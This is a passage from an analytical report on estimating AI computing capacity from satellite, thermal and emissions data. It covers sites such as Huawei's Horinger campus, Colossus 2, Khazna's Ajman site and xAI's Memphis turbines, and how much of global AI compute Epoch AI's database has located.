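Each 910C counts as 0.76 H100-equivalents, so 105,000 of them provide about 80,000, and the 910Bs bring the total to 81,000. Cottier and Bye give a 90 per cent range of 36,000 to 141,000. Part of that range comes from uncertainty about the cooling. If a power estimate is within a factor of 1.4 of the truth 80 per cent of the time, and is equally likely to be too high or too low, then 90 per cent of the time it should be within a factor of about 1.54, which would give a range of 53,000 to 125,000. The share of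 racks in use is also uncertain, because 76 per cent is an average for a zone with many other data centres. If Huawei's three buildings were full, they would have about 107,000 H100-equivalents.

Official figures allow a rough check of Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei's campus. ABC Color's *Mongolia Interior, la región china que pasa de la ganadería* (2026), a report by the Spanish news agency EFE, cites local documents that put AI computing across the whole zone at 146,000 petaflops. A petaflop is a quadrillion operations per second. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's campus alone has 160,000 petaflops of 8-bit computing, more than the official total for a zone with 62 data centre projects at various stages. The officials are probably counting 16-bit calculations, of which the same chips can do about half as many. Huawei's campus would then have 80,000 petaflops, or 55 per cent of the total.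 If the officials are counting 8-bit calculations, the whole zone has only about 74,000 H100-equivalents and Epoch AI's central estimate for Huawei is too high, though 74,000 is well within its range.

These figures do not measure how busy the chips are. According to ABC Color, the Chinese internet company Tencent has estimated that AI chips in China's computing centres are in use less than 30 per cent of the time on average.

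### Horinger and Colossus 2

Cottier and Bye compare Horinger with SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, which has about 14 times as much compute. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) put that site at 1,112,000 H100-equivalents on 946 MW of IT power in August 2026. Its operating IT power was 5.6 times Horinger's, and its chips provided about 2.5 times as much compute per megawatt. A campus of Huawei 910Cs with as much power as Colossus 2 would therefore have only about 40 per cent of its compute.

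Across Cottier and Bye's range for Horinger, Colossus 2 is 8 to 31 times larger. The gap has probably widened since August, because Colossus 2 now has 1,246 MW of IT power. If its compute grew in proportion, it has about 1.46 million H100-equivalents, or 18 times Horinger's.

Horinger's planned fifth building would narrow the gap less than its power suggests, raising the site's IT power by 63 per cent but its compute by only 36 per cent. Epoch AI expects the building to use Huawei's new Ascend 950DT chips, which it rates at only about half an H100 each.

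H100-equivalents measure only peak calculating speed, but a chip's usefulness also depends on its memory and on how fast it exchanges data with other chips. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, describes Epoch AI's separate index for inference. The index estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when a model works as an agent with a long text already in memory. Nvidia's GB300, which uses the B300 chip, scores 8 times as high as the H200 but has only about 2.5 times its peak speed. In a test with one large model, the GB300 reached about half the speed that the index implied. Colossus 2 has B200s and B300s, so its lead over Horinger is still probably larger for inference than the factor of 14 suggests.

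### Heim and Pilz's objection

In late 2024 Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who research the governance of AI compute, argued that satellite images were of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power. According to the Federation of American Scientists' summary of their argument, it is difficult to determine the number of chips, the type of chip or the power consumption from an image. The Federation accepts that images cannot show chips or other indoor hardware, but considers them valuable for independently checking visible equipment and construction, and for making broad estimates of capacity.

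With the cooling model, analysts can now estimate how much power a site could use, but not how much it actually uses, so the objection about power is only partly resolved.

Heim and Pilz are still right that an image does not reveal the type of chip. Epoch AI infers the type from sales data, which works well when the owner makes its own chips, as at Horinger, or announces what it has bought. It works much less well at a site like VNET's in Ulanqab, where even the owner is uncertain. The number of chips depends on both the power and the type, so it can be no more certain than either. For the Horinger estimate, images supplied the cooling capacity and the dates, while the type of chip came from sales estimates and the share of racks in use from a reported figure for the zone. TecnoAndroid wrongly reports that the estimate relies only on what is visible from above.

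Rack layouts might also help identify the type of chip. According to heise online, Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 takes up 16 racks, 12 for the chips and 4 for network switches, so it draws about 35 kilowatts per rack. Nvidia's NVL72 rack draws more than 100. A hall of 910Cs therefore needs at least three times as many racks as a hall of B200s with the same power, and the builder has to plan the floor, pipes and cables to suit. An image taken before the roof goes on could show some of this, but servers normally arrive much later, so the racks themselves are more likely to appear in indoor photographs. SemiAnalysis used a post by Musk to establish that Colossus 2 had some racks in July 2025. Epoch AI's published method does not use layouts. Layouts could help distinguish Huawei's chips from Nvidia's, but not B200s from B300s, which Nvidia sells in the same 72-chip format. That would not matter for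 an estimate in H100-equivalents, since the two have about the same peak speed.

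## Is a site being built and run as its owner says?

Satellite images show a data centre being built, so they are a better check on an owner's claims about construction than on its claims about hardware. They are less useful once construction ends, when analysts have to look for exhaust, heat or moving fans to tell whether the site is running.

### From cleared land to a working site

The Federation of American Scientists divides the construction of a large data centre into eight stages that an analyst can follow from above. It applied these stages to a site in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, using images from May 2024 to November 2025.

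| Stage | What an image shows | At Ajman |
|---|---|---|
| Site clearing | Bare ground, fenced yards, vehicles | May 2024 |
| Data hall planning | Outline of the plot, first roads | October–November 2024 |
| Foundations | A dark base layer, then pale concrete slabs | April–June 2025 |
| Steel framing | Thin metal supports on the slabs | Nearly complete in August 2025 |
| Roofing | A roof over the frame | Well advanced in November 2025 |
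| Cladding | Outer walls | After the last image |
| Cooling and substations | Chillers or towers, transformers | After the last image |
| Commissioning | Moving fans, vapour, heat | After the last image |

Free Sentinel-2 images are too coarse to show the construction stages between clearing and roofing, because the parts of a steel frame are much thinner than a 10-metre pixel.

A developer who has cleared the land usually goes on to build. *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* (2026), by SynMax, a company that sells satellite monitoring of energy and data centre projects, counts 136 GW of projects on cleared land. Developers had cancelled only one of these projects, a 150 MW solar farm. The projects seem to be largely power plants, and many are unfinished, so more cancellations may follow. SynMax also found that the wait between clearing and the first structure can be very long, so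 cleared land is better evidence that a site will open than of when it will open.

### Ajman

Khazna Data Centers, the Emirati company that owns the Ajman site, announced the project on 15 October 2024 as a 100 MW data centre with 20 halls of 5 MW each, and said it had broken ground. A Sentinel-2 image from the day before shows the outline of the plot and a dark line across it. A sharper image from a month later shows that the line was the beginning of a road, so Khazna had broken ground as it said.

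On 21 April 2025 Khazna reported that the steel structures were complete. An image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations and bare earth across much of the eastern side. In images from 28 May and 10 June, builders were still laying concrete over the dark base layer. By 22 August metal supports stood on most of the slab, but there were none at the eastern end. If these supports are the "steel structures", Khazna announced their completion at least four months early.

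The Federation acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by the phrase, possibly parts that had not yet reached the site. An image can disprove a claim only if the claim is about something visible, and builders often use terms loosely.

Dates are easier to test. In October 2024 Khazna promised that the site would be operational by the third quarter of 2025 and complete within 15 months. Large data centres usually take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning, according to the Federation, and images from April 2025 showed unfinished foundations, which ruled out a working site by September. Khazna revised its timetable the same month, moving the end of the "initial project phase" to December 2026, 26 months after the announcement.

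### A pause at Fairwater

Construction of the second phase of Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin paused in January 2025. Epoch AI, which followed the site in images from Airbus, concluded that the phase would probably take longer than Microsoft had planned.

To tell that work has stopped, an analyst needs at least two images, taken far enough apart that the builders would normally have made visible progress between them. Even then, the images do not show why it stopped, which could be a change of design, a late delivery or a loss of interest in the site. Epoch AI's forecast for Fairwater in 2028 treats the pause as a delay.

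### Colossus 2 and the missing gigawatt

On 17 January 2026 Elon Musk announced on X that xAI's Colossus 2 was operational, calling it the world's first gigawatt training cluster, and said it would grow to 1.5 GW in April. Two days later Epoch AI posted that the site was running but did not have enough cooling to run 550,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips at full power, even in winter. Epoch AI expected the site to reach 1 GW in May. *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*, published by Tom's Hardware, puts the site's cooling capacity in January at 350 MW.

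Epoch AI tested the claim against a figure of 550,000 chips, which would need about 1,155 MW of IT power at 2.1 kilowatts per chip. Cooling of 350 MW, divided by an overhead of 1.08 to 1.16, supports only 302 to 324 MW of IT power. That is enough for roughly 150,000 chips, a little over a quarter of the number tested.

Epoch AI's record of the site shows how the equipment arrived.

| Date | What the images showed | IT power in use |
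|---|---|---|
| 8 September 2025 | 121 air-cooled chillers; gas turbines in place but not fully connected | None yet |
| 19 October 2025 | Turbines apparently connected | 239 MW |
| 13 January 2026 | First array of large fans almost complete, two more begun | 239 MW |
| 6 April 2026 | First array running, second about half built | 490 MW |
| 15 June 2026 | Enough cooling for about 850 MW; roof of a third building half finished | 946 MW |

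A later company filing supports Epoch AI. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 and then filed a share prospectus, in which false statements carry legal penalties. According to SpaceX's *S-1/A*, the two Colossus sites together had reached about 1.0 GW of compute power by 31 March. Musk had claimed that much for one of them ten weeks earlier. The filing also lists two clusters that were online at Colossus 2, each with 110,000 chips, at 210 MW and 220 MW.

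Epoch AI reached its conclusion from cooling equipment before SpaceX published those figures, so this was a test of the method. The later entries in the table are less independent, because Epoch AI calculated IT power by multiplying SpaceX's own cluster figures by the IT overhead of 1.14, which turns 210 MW into 239, 430 into 490 and 830 into 946. The images mainly supplied the dates. In June they also provided a check on the size, since the cooling could support about 850 MW of IT power and the gas turbines about 900, 5 to 10 per cent below the published 946.

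Epoch AI's forecasts for the site have also slipped. In November 2025 it expected Colossus 2 to pass 1 GW of total facility power in February 2026. In January it forecast May instead, which was much more accurate. The site passed 1 GW between early April, when its 490 MW of IT power implied a total of at most about 690 MW, and mid-June, when 946 MW of IT power implied at least 1,135 MW.

Images also help to interpret SpaceX's claim in the filing that it brought the first cluster at Colossus 2 online in 91 days, compared with about two years for a typical 100 MW data centre built on empty land. SemiAnalysis dates the start of the project to 7 March 2025, when xAI acquired a warehouse and two neighbouring plots. Epoch AI considers the first cluster to have been running by 19 October, 226 days later. Counting back 91 days from 19 October gives 20 July, around the time the first racks appeared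 in the building, so the company probably counted from the installation of the computers. Seven and a half months is still very fast, but xAI did not have to put up the building, unlike the developer in SpaceX's comparison.

### Counting turbines in Memphis

The first Colossus site, also in Memphis, opened in 2024 before the grid could supply all its power, and xAI made up the difference with gas turbines. A public dispute followed over how many turbines there were, which images largely settled.

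| Date | Source | Turbines |
|---|---|---|
| 31 March 2025 | Photographs from an aeroplane | 35 |
| April 2025 | Thermal images from an aeroplane | 33 of the 35 hot |
| 1 July 2025 | Satellite image | At least 24 |
| 2 July 2025 | County air permit | 15 allowed |
| 19 October 2025 | Satellite image | 12 |

The Southern Environmental Law Center, the legal charity behind both flights, opposed the turbines on behalf of local groups. When it published the first photographs, the mayor of Memphis said that only 15 of the 35 turbines were running. The charity then arranged a second flight with a thermal camera. Its *Resistance to Elon Musk’s xAI facility in South Memphis gets stronger* reports that 33 were giving off significant heat. A turbine stays hot for some time after it stops, so the image does not prove that all 33 were generating at that moment, but it does rule out most of them being in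 storage.

Published accounts disagree about what xAI was allowed to do in the spring of 2025. The Federation writes that xAI was offered permits for 15 temporary turbines in 2024. Data Center Dynamics' *xAI doubles number of onsite gas turbines at Memphis data center* also gives 15 as the number already permitted, and Cleanview gives it as the original limit. By these accounts, xAI had a permit and exceeded it.

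*Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI*, by the charity Southern Environmental Law Center, reports that the Shelby County Health Department replied to a records request in August 2024 that it had no permits for the site. xAI applied for 15 turbines only in January 2025, and the county approved them on 2 July. The charity was a party to the dispute, but its account is specific and fits the county's own argument. *'A different set of rules'*, by the American news organisation Floodlight, reports that county officials maintained the turbines did not need a permit, which they would hardly have argued if they had already issued one. In spring 2025 xAI therefore had 35 turbines and no permit for any of them, though it had applied for 15.

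No image could show whether that was lawful, which was a question for regulators. In January 2026 the federal Environmental Protection Agency said that turbines need permits even if they are portable or temporary.

The images also help to date the removal of the extra turbines. According to the charity's history, xAI removed all the unpermitted turbines after a letter on 17 June 2025 threatened a lawsuit. Southern Environmental Law Center's *Memphis health leaders grant air permit for xAI data center* (2025) reports that many were still there in a satellite image from 1 July. By October the count was below the limit. Cleanview also found 12 turbines in satellite images, each of about 16.5 MW, or roughly 198 MW in total.

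Local residents first noticed the turbines, and the count came from an aeroplane. The Federation argues that a satellite image would have worked equally well, and the counts from July and October support this. But an analyst would still have needed a reason to look at that lot.

### Measuring exhaust from orbit

Colossus 2 has its own gas plant about 1.5 km away, across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. The turbines were visible there on 8 September 2025. According to the charity, neighbours' noise complaints in November were the first public sign that the plant was running. A pollution-monitoring satellite detected its exhaust in December.

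That detection comes from Gauld and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Carbon Mapper, an organisation that tracks emissions from the air and from orbit. They used NASA's TEMPO instrument to look for nitrogen dioxide, a pollutant. Burning gas at high temperature produces both nitrogen dioxide and nitric oxide, which are together called nitrogen oxides.

The team first compared nitrogen dioxide levels before and after the plant opened. From April–July 2025 to April–July 2026, the average amount within 10 km rose by 50 per cent. The highest values moved from over Memphis, north-east of the plant, to immediately north of it, which is downwind on average. The wind was about 15 per cent weaker in the second period, too small a change to explain the rise. Another gas plant nearby emitted only about 20 kg of nitrogen oxides an hour, according to monitors in its chimneys.

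Weather can easily hide a smaller effect. Between 2024 and 2025, before the Southaven plant existed, the peak concentration in the same area fell by about 20 per cent, which the team attributes to stronger wind. An earlier study using NASA data, reported in *TIME*, found that nitrogen dioxide rose 3 per cent after the first Colossus opened, but a change that small is hard to link to one site.

The team next calculated the rate of emission from the plume. A single TEMPO image is too noisy for this, and the plume changes direction with the wind. They therefore took all the cloud-free images from a two-week period with wind of at least 3 metres a second and rotated each one so that the wind always blew the same way. When the rotated images are averaged, the plume adds up along one line and the random noise cancels out. To remove the city's own pollution, they then subtracted the pattern seen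 between December 2024 and June 2025, before the turbines arrived.

To estimate the emission rate, the team added up the nitrogen dioxide along lines drawn across the plume, in kilograms per metre, and multiplied by the wind speed in metres per second. They also multiplied by 1.38 to allow for nitric oxide, which TEMPO does not measure. The estimates vary with distance downwind because much of the gas near the chimneys has not yet become nitrogen dioxide, and far away it has begun to break down. The team kept only the highest fifth of the estimates, which come from the stretch in between.

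Finally, they tested the method on seven American power plants whose chimneys have continuous monitors. TEMPO's estimates were too low by a factor of 1.78 on average, and by between 1.44 and 1.89 at individual plants. They corrected for this:

489 kg per hour × 1.78 = 870 kg per hour

This is the average for the period after February 2026, with an uncertainty of 165 kg per hour. Most of the uncertainty comes from variation between the eleven two-week periods, and the rest from the correction factor. The first detection, in December 2025, was 530 ± 220 kg per hour, and the August 2026 figure was about 1,250 ± 235 kg per hour.

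In March 2026 the state of Mississippi had given xAI a permit to build 41 permanent turbines with equipment that removes most of the nitrogen oxides from the exhaust. The limits for those 41 turbines add up to 47 kg per hour, and the measured average is about 19 times as high (95 per cent range 11 to 26). The company's reports to the state explain the difference. By August it had 69 turbines at Southaven, mostly temporary ones on trailers, and in late July only 14 of them had the equipment. Regulators could already count the turbines from the company's list, and the satellite data added the amount of nitrogen oxides they emitted.

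The correction factor is the least certain part of the calculation, because the seven plants are in remote places with little other pollution, while Colossus 2 is next to a city, where the team had to remove the background in a different way. The conclusion holds without the correction, since 489 kg per hour is still more than ten times the expected level. The size of the bias is also plausible, because Beaudry and colleagues, using a different method and a different version of the TEMPO data, found estimates for large power plants about 30 per cent too low.

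Earthjustice's *NAACP Asks Court for Emergency Action to Stop Illegal Air Pollution*, which concerns a lawsuit over the plant, puts the potential emissions of 33 unpermitted turbines at 2,508 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. Taken as US tons, that is about 260 kg per hour, well below the satellite figure even before the correction. Some of the difference may come from turbines that arrived later, since the site had 55 without the equipment by August. The plaintiffs may also have assumed cleaner turbines than those on the site.

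The method works at Southaven because the plant emits so much. According to Gauld and colleagues, emissions at the level expected under the permit, 47 kg per hour, would have been undetectable. The scatter in a single two-week estimate is 213 kg per hour, more than four times as much. TEMPO would have detected nothing if xAI had built the plant it described, or if the plant had never started. An image with no visible emissions therefore doesn't prove that an owner is keeping to its permit. A data centre that runs on grid electricity has no exhaust to measure except from its backup generators.

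### What thermal images add

Thermal images can show when a data centre starts up, because its chillers or dry coolers begin to blow out heat and its transformers warm up as they carry current. Before that, the equipment may look finished in an ordinary image, but it is about the same temperature as its surroundings.

On 9 March 2026, SynMax flew a thermal drone over a site in Vineland, New Jersey, owned by the data centre company Nebius. An industry database listed the first building, of 50 MW, as operational since October 2025, but its rooftop cooling, though fully installed, was uniformly cold. The second building, supposedly running since February, was still a steel frame. The evidence is stronger for the second building, because the first could in principle have held a few servers that gave off too little heat to warm the roof. SynMax sells these flights to traders and investors and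 published no response from Nebius.

Aircraft and drones fly low enough to show each machine separately. The only high-resolution thermal satellites so far belong to SatVu, whose claims go much further than its published evidence. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) offers investors proof of when a site goes live, "often visible days or weeks before public announcements". SatVu also claims that its images show which substation units and cooling systems are under load, and whether an operator's stated capacity matches activity on site.

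SatVu's demonstration is an image of a bitcoin-mining data centre in Rockdale, Texas. Lagonsin (2026), in *SatVu maps crypto miners' heat from space in Texas*, reports SatVu's statement that the image separates the active parts of the campus from the dormant ones. SatVu published no meter readings or operator's records to check this against. The image was also probably more than two years old, because SatVu's first satellite worked only from June to December 2023, according to the European Space Agency's *About HotSat-1*, and its second did not reach orbit until 30 March 2026. A single old image can show that one part of a site was hotter than another, but not that SatVu would have detected the day a site started operating.

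The first images from the second satellite, HotSat-2, come closer to such a test, though not on a data centre. SatVu's *First light, real insight* (2026) describes refineries in Cuba and India and a gas plant in Australia. HotSat-2 photographed the Cuban refinery on 25 April 2026, two days before the government announced its first products from domestic crude oil. That fits the claim that heat can reveal activity before an announcement, but SatVu chose the example, and two days is a short lead.

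HotSat-2 also has physical limits that the marketing leaves out:

- An air-cooled chiller measures roughly 12 metres by 2.4, so it is narrower than one of the satellite's 3.5-metre pixels. The satellite can show that a row of chillers is warm, but will often not be able to show how many of them are on.
- SatVu describes its service as working regardless of weather, but thermal cameras cannot see through thick cloud.
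- WMO's *Satellite* entry for HotSat-2, from the World Meteorological Organization, shows that it crosses the equator around noon. It therefore passes most places near midday and again near midnight. At midday the sun heats roofs whether or not the computers are running, so the night passes are more useful.

Tests of thermal imaging by outsiders who don't sell images have used aircraft and drones. One was the flight over Memphis. In another, Floodlight's journalists used thermal drone footage to report that xAI was running turbines at Southaven in breach of clean air rules. Both looked at gas turbines, whose exhaust is far hotter than the air leaving a chiller and much easier to see. Epoch AI's use of thermal drones at data centres is the best evidence so far that thermal imaging works on cooling equipment.

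### How hard the chips are working

Finding out that a site is running is easier than finding out how much of it is in use. Operators often spread the load over all their chillers, including the spare ones, so every unit may look warm in a thermal image whether the computers are drawing half their maximum power or nearly all of it. To estimate the load, an analyst would need to know the temperature of the air leaving each unit and how fast the fans were moving it, and would have to measure both often, because the load can change within minutes.

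The exhaust at Southaven gives only a rough idea of the load. Emissions rose more slowly than the number of turbines, which suggests that xAI did not use all of them at once. In principle, an analyst could calculate the electricity generated by dividing the emissions by the amount a turbine gives off per kilowatt-hour. Gauld and colleagues calculate a rate of 0.93 grams, but they do so by dividing the measured emissions by the capacity of the turbines without the cleaning equipment, so using it to work out how much of that capacity was running would be circular.

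Owners' figures do not show actual use either. The 1.0 GW in SpaceX's filing is the number of chips installed multiplied by the power each can draw. The company states that this figure "does not represent actual power consumption or utilization", and it publishes no measure of either.

Even an exact measurement of a site's electricity use would not show exactly how its chips are being used. If a hall is drawing 70 per cent of its maximum power, every chip may be running at 70 per cent, or seven in ten may be running at full power while the others are switched off. Chips also draw power while they wait for data from other chips, which happens constantly in large training runs. Two sites with the same chips and electricity use can therefore complete very different numbers of calculations, depending on the software and the network inside the building.

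## How much of the world's AI computing has been found?

The checks described so far all start from a site already found. Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46 per cent of the AI compute installed worldwide on 3 December 2026. The 90 per cent interval is 30 to 79 per cent, so the database could be missing between 21 and 70 per cent of the total.

The share has tripled in about a year:

| Date | Sites in the database | Estimated share of global AI compute |
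|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 13 | 15% |
| 31 March 2026 | 56 (charted in June) | 26% |
| 16 September 2026 | 86 | 44% |
| 3 December 2026 | 99 (late November) | 46% |

Epoch AI's first list, of 13 American sites, covered 15 per cent of the world's AI computing. 404 Media's article on the project gives the figure correctly, but its title, *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, could lead readers to mistake it for the share that owners are hiding. The other 85 per cent was missing from the list, which does not mean that owners were hiding it.

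AI compute is concentrated enough that a short list of sites can cover a lot of it. Pilz, Rahman and colleagues estimated in *AI Supercomputers* that an older Epoch AI database covered 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputer performance in March 2025. That database, built mainly from company disclosures and press reports, now has more than 500 entries. The 13 sites on the newer list reached about the same share.

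Between September and December 2026 the database gained 13 sites, but its share of the world's AI computing rose only from 44 to 46 per cent because the total was growing too. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the compute of the AI chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months. If the installed total grows at the same rate, it rose by about 22 per cent in those 11 weeks, so the compute at the listed sites had to rise by about 27 per cent to produce that increase in share.

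### From chip sales to a percentage

Epoch AI divides the compute at the operating sites in its database by the compute of all the AI chips sold. For 31 March 2026, Epoch AI gives both numbers:

5.2 million ÷ 20.2 million H100-equivalents = 26%

The 20.2 million covers chips sold up to the end of 2025, because Epoch AI assumes that a chip takes three months to go into service. Sales are growing so fast that assuming a six-month delay would lower the installed total in March to about 16 million and raise the coverage to about 32 per cent.

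Chip companies do not consistently publish how many chips they sell, so Epoch AI estimates most of the total from their financial accounts. For Nvidia, it splits AI chip revenue between chip models, then uses estimated prices to calculate the number sold. If Nvidia earned $35 billion from B200s in a quarter, at $35,000 each, it would have sold a million of them, or 2.5 million H100-equivalents. At $30,000 each, the number would be 17 per cent higher.

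Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* covers Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, which account for the large majority of AI compute. The Nvidia figures are the most reliable, because the company has disclosed some of its shipments. The Amazon figures are the least reliable. They are based partly on Epoch AI's analysis of Amazon's data centres, so the estimate of total compute is not fully independent of the estimate of how much has been found.

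Most of the sales estimates could be wrong by a factor of about 1.5 either way. An error of that size in the total would by itself widen the 46 per cent estimate to a range of 31 to 69 per cent, which accounts for most of the published interval, and uncertainty in the site estimates accounts for the rest. Epoch AI expects its compute figure for a typical site to be within a factor of 1.5 of the truth 80 per cent of the time, and within 1.3 for the record-holding sites, which it has studied more closely. Random errors at 99 sites would largely cancel out, but an error common to all of them, such as a wrong figure for the power each chip needs, would not.

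The total also leaves out smaller chip makers, which makes the coverage look better than it is. Epoch AI does not subtract retired chips, which has the opposite effect. Both effects are probably small. Sales are growing so fast that most of the world's AI compute is less than two years old.

### Known owners, unknown addresses

Epoch AI has identified the owners of far more AI compute than it has located. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how states could enforce an agreement on AI, reports that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. Both figures actually count H100-equivalents, and 20.2 million is Epoch AI's total for compute sold through 2025. The study also reports that Epoch AI has located 15 per cent of the 20.2 million, but that share dates from November 2025 and the total is later. The correct share of that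 total is 26 per cent.

| Owner | H100-equivalents sold through 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Named companies outside China | 15.7 million | 78% |
| Chinese companies, as a group | 1.12 million | 6% |
| Others | 3.36 million | 17% |

Five American companies, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle, own 71 per cent of the world's AI computing, according to Epoch AI. Google alone has about a quarter of the total. To estimate how many of Nvidia's chips each customer has, Epoch AI combines Nvidia's statements about how much of its revenue comes from the largest cloud companies with analysts' estimates and the buyers' capital spending.

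These figures put an upper limit on how much of the missing compute could have unknown owners. In March 2026 Epoch AI had located 5.2 million H100-equivalents, leaving 15.0 million unlocated. Even if every located chip belonged to one of the named companies, those companies would still own 10.5 million of the rest. Well-known companies therefore owned at least 70 per cent of the compute missing from the database, but Epoch AI did not know which buildings held it.

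Most of the 3.36 million H100-equivalents in the last row are not hidden either. Epoch AI's *FAQ* lists four kinds of owner: smaller cloud companies that specialise in AI, projects backed by governments outside the United States, businesses that buy their own chips, and research bodies such as the American national laboratories. The largest of the smaller cloud companies, CoreWeave, had about 850 MW of active capacity. If that is IT power, it would support about 590,000 H100-equivalents using only H100s, or a million using only B200s. CoreWeave, which is listed on the stock market, could therefore account for between a sixth and a third of the row.

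Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of the 4.5 million outside the first row, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for. This is a judgement that depends on uncertain sales estimates. If the total of 20.2 million were 5 per cent too low, that error alone would add another million.

### How analysts find a site

Epoch AI finds most data centres through company announcements, news reports, other databases and social media, and only then looks for them in satellite images. Stargate Abilene was already in its older database. A company called Aterio reported the Goodnight site in Texas, and the New York Times first alerted Epoch AI to Amazon's data centres in Mississippi.

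Epoch AI's search in Mississippi combined a news report with satellite images. According to the report, some of the data centres were in Madison County, which covers about 1,900 square kilometres. Epoch AI's analysts looked over satellite images of the county in Google Earth and noticed a large area of freshly cleared land. They zoomed in and found buildings there, which they then matched to Amazon's Indiana site.

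When an image search fails, Epoch AI uses AI tools to search text sources, and often finds a more precise address in a permit. According to Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers*, there is no downloadable public list of planned American data centres, and developers make them harder to find by working through holding companies with uninformative names for as long as they can. Meta used one called Wildcat LLC.

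Satellite images sometimes reveal data centres that nobody was looking for. While searching a business park in New Albany, Ohio, for part of Meta's Prometheus site, Epoch AI found data centres belonging to Amazon and Microsoft. But it was searching there because it already knew the park contained a data centre, and companies tend to build near each other, where power and fibre are available.

The Federation of American Scientists warns in its guide that even the largest data centres may be impossible to identify from satellite images alone, because the buildings can look too generic. It considers automatic detection mostly conceptual so far. A program would need many labelled images to learn from, and would have to tell data centres apart from other industrial buildings.

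Cost is another obstacle to searching from scratch. LandInfo charges $32.50 per square kilometre for a new 30 cm image, so covering Madison County would cost about $62,000. Covering the contiguous United States once, about 8 million square kilometres, would cost $260 million. A large buyer would negotiate a lower price. Archive images are much cheaper but may be too old to show a site that was built in a year.

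### What the database leaves out

Some gaps are deliberate, because Epoch AI generally includes only data centres that started operating in 2024 or later or are under construction. It looks for the largest sites first, so its coverage of those is much better than 46 per cent. It believes few sites are larger than the ones it has identified, though it may have missed a large one outside the United States.

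Most of the AI computing not yet found is probably in smaller sites. Epoch AI warns that many data centres below 100 MW could together hold a significant amount of compute, and that some are so obscure that no news report or database mentions them, though Epoch AI's database includes some sites below 50 MW. Its five largest sites have a combined 4.4 GW of IT power, and the other 94 average 120 MW.

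The 15.0 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI had not located in March 2026 would fill about 130 sites of 100 MW if they were all B200s, or about 220 if they were all H100s, so they need not be spread across thousands of small buildings. In the United States alone, Cleanview counts about 100 operating data centres of at least 100 MW, out of more than 1,300 of all sizes, according to CBS News. Some of the 100 do ordinary cloud computing and hold few AI chips.

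The lack of public permits makes data centres harder to find outside the United States. Some American local governments publish more permits than others, and the differences between countries are even larger. Without permits, an analyst has no list of generators, no blueprint and often no address. Of the 56 sites Epoch AI charted in June 2026, five were outside the United States, one each in China, Malaysia, Indonesia, Portugal and the United Arab Emirates.

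The Chinese site was Alibaba's campus at Zhangbei, with about 130,000 H100-equivalents. That is about 12 per cent of the computing power Chinese companies had officially bought by the end of 2025, less than half the share found worldwide. Epoch AI has since added more Chinese sites, including Huawei's at Horinger.

The amount of AI compute in China is also uncertain. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Chinese companies' share of the world total at just over 5 per cent, but that excludes chips smuggled past American export controls. It cites an estimate by Grunewald and Fist that more than 100,000 Nvidia chips were smuggled in 2024. Nvidia was paid for those chips, so the world total presumably includes them under another owner.

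ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives two estimates, both about two and a half times Epoch AI's 1.12 million H100-equivalents. One analyst added up chip shipments, smuggling, domestic production and Chinese use of Western cloud services, and got about 2.7 million. Another estimated how much compute China's AI industry needs for its work and got 2.8 million, but admits that this method involves more guessing. Both estimates include computers that Chinese companies rent abroad, so the gap of about 1.6 million is not all undiscovered computing in China.

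### How small a site can be and still stand out

Koopmanschap and Barten worked out how small a data centre can be before it looks like any other building, assuming nobody is trying to hide it. They compared the cooling equipment of three sizes of facility with the equipment on or beside ordinary American commercial buildings.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | How common it is elsewhere |
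|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Rows of cooling towers on the ground, or a large water-cooled chiller plant | 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 m² have a cooling tower, but only 3% of smaller ones |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Central chillers serve 3% of commercial buildings, including hospitals, hotels and offices |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A few small outdoor units | Packaged air conditioners serve 43% of commercial buildings |

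A data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents can fit into about 2,000 square metres, less than a third of a football pitch. Its cooling makes it stand out, because buildings of that size rarely need cooling towers. A facility with 1,000 needs only the kind of chiller that a supermarket might have, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container.

The size limit is in effect a limit on power, so the amount of compute a site can hold below it depends on the chip. At the power per chip worked out earlier, 10 MW of IT power supports about 5,000 H100-equivalents with Huawei's Ascend 910C, 7,000 with Nvidia's H100 or 12,000 with Nvidia's B200. As chips become more efficient, a site that looks the same can hold more compute.

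Koopmanschap and Barten's claim that satellites reliably detect sites above 10 MW rests on one test of the *Data Center Classifier*, which the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer published in 2025. The classifier uses satellite images to determine whether a site is a data centre. It recognised every data centre above 10 MW in the sample and missed all four below that level (3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW).

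Four sites are too few to locate a threshold. A classifier that recognises half of all small data centres would still miss four in a row about 6 per cent of the time. None of the missed sites was between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the classifier's limit could be anywhere in that range. A perfect score above 10 MW is also weak evidence unless it covers many sites. For example, a classifier that misses one site in four would still find all of ten sites about 6 per cent of the time. Koopmanschap and Barten list their reliance on a single analysis as a limitation of their study, and note that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

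### Searching a million buildings

Clymer's test and the Federation's doubts are compatible, because recognising a data centre in a given image is much easier than finding one among all the buildings in a country. Data centres are so rare that even with an accurate classifier, most of the buildings it flagged would be something else.

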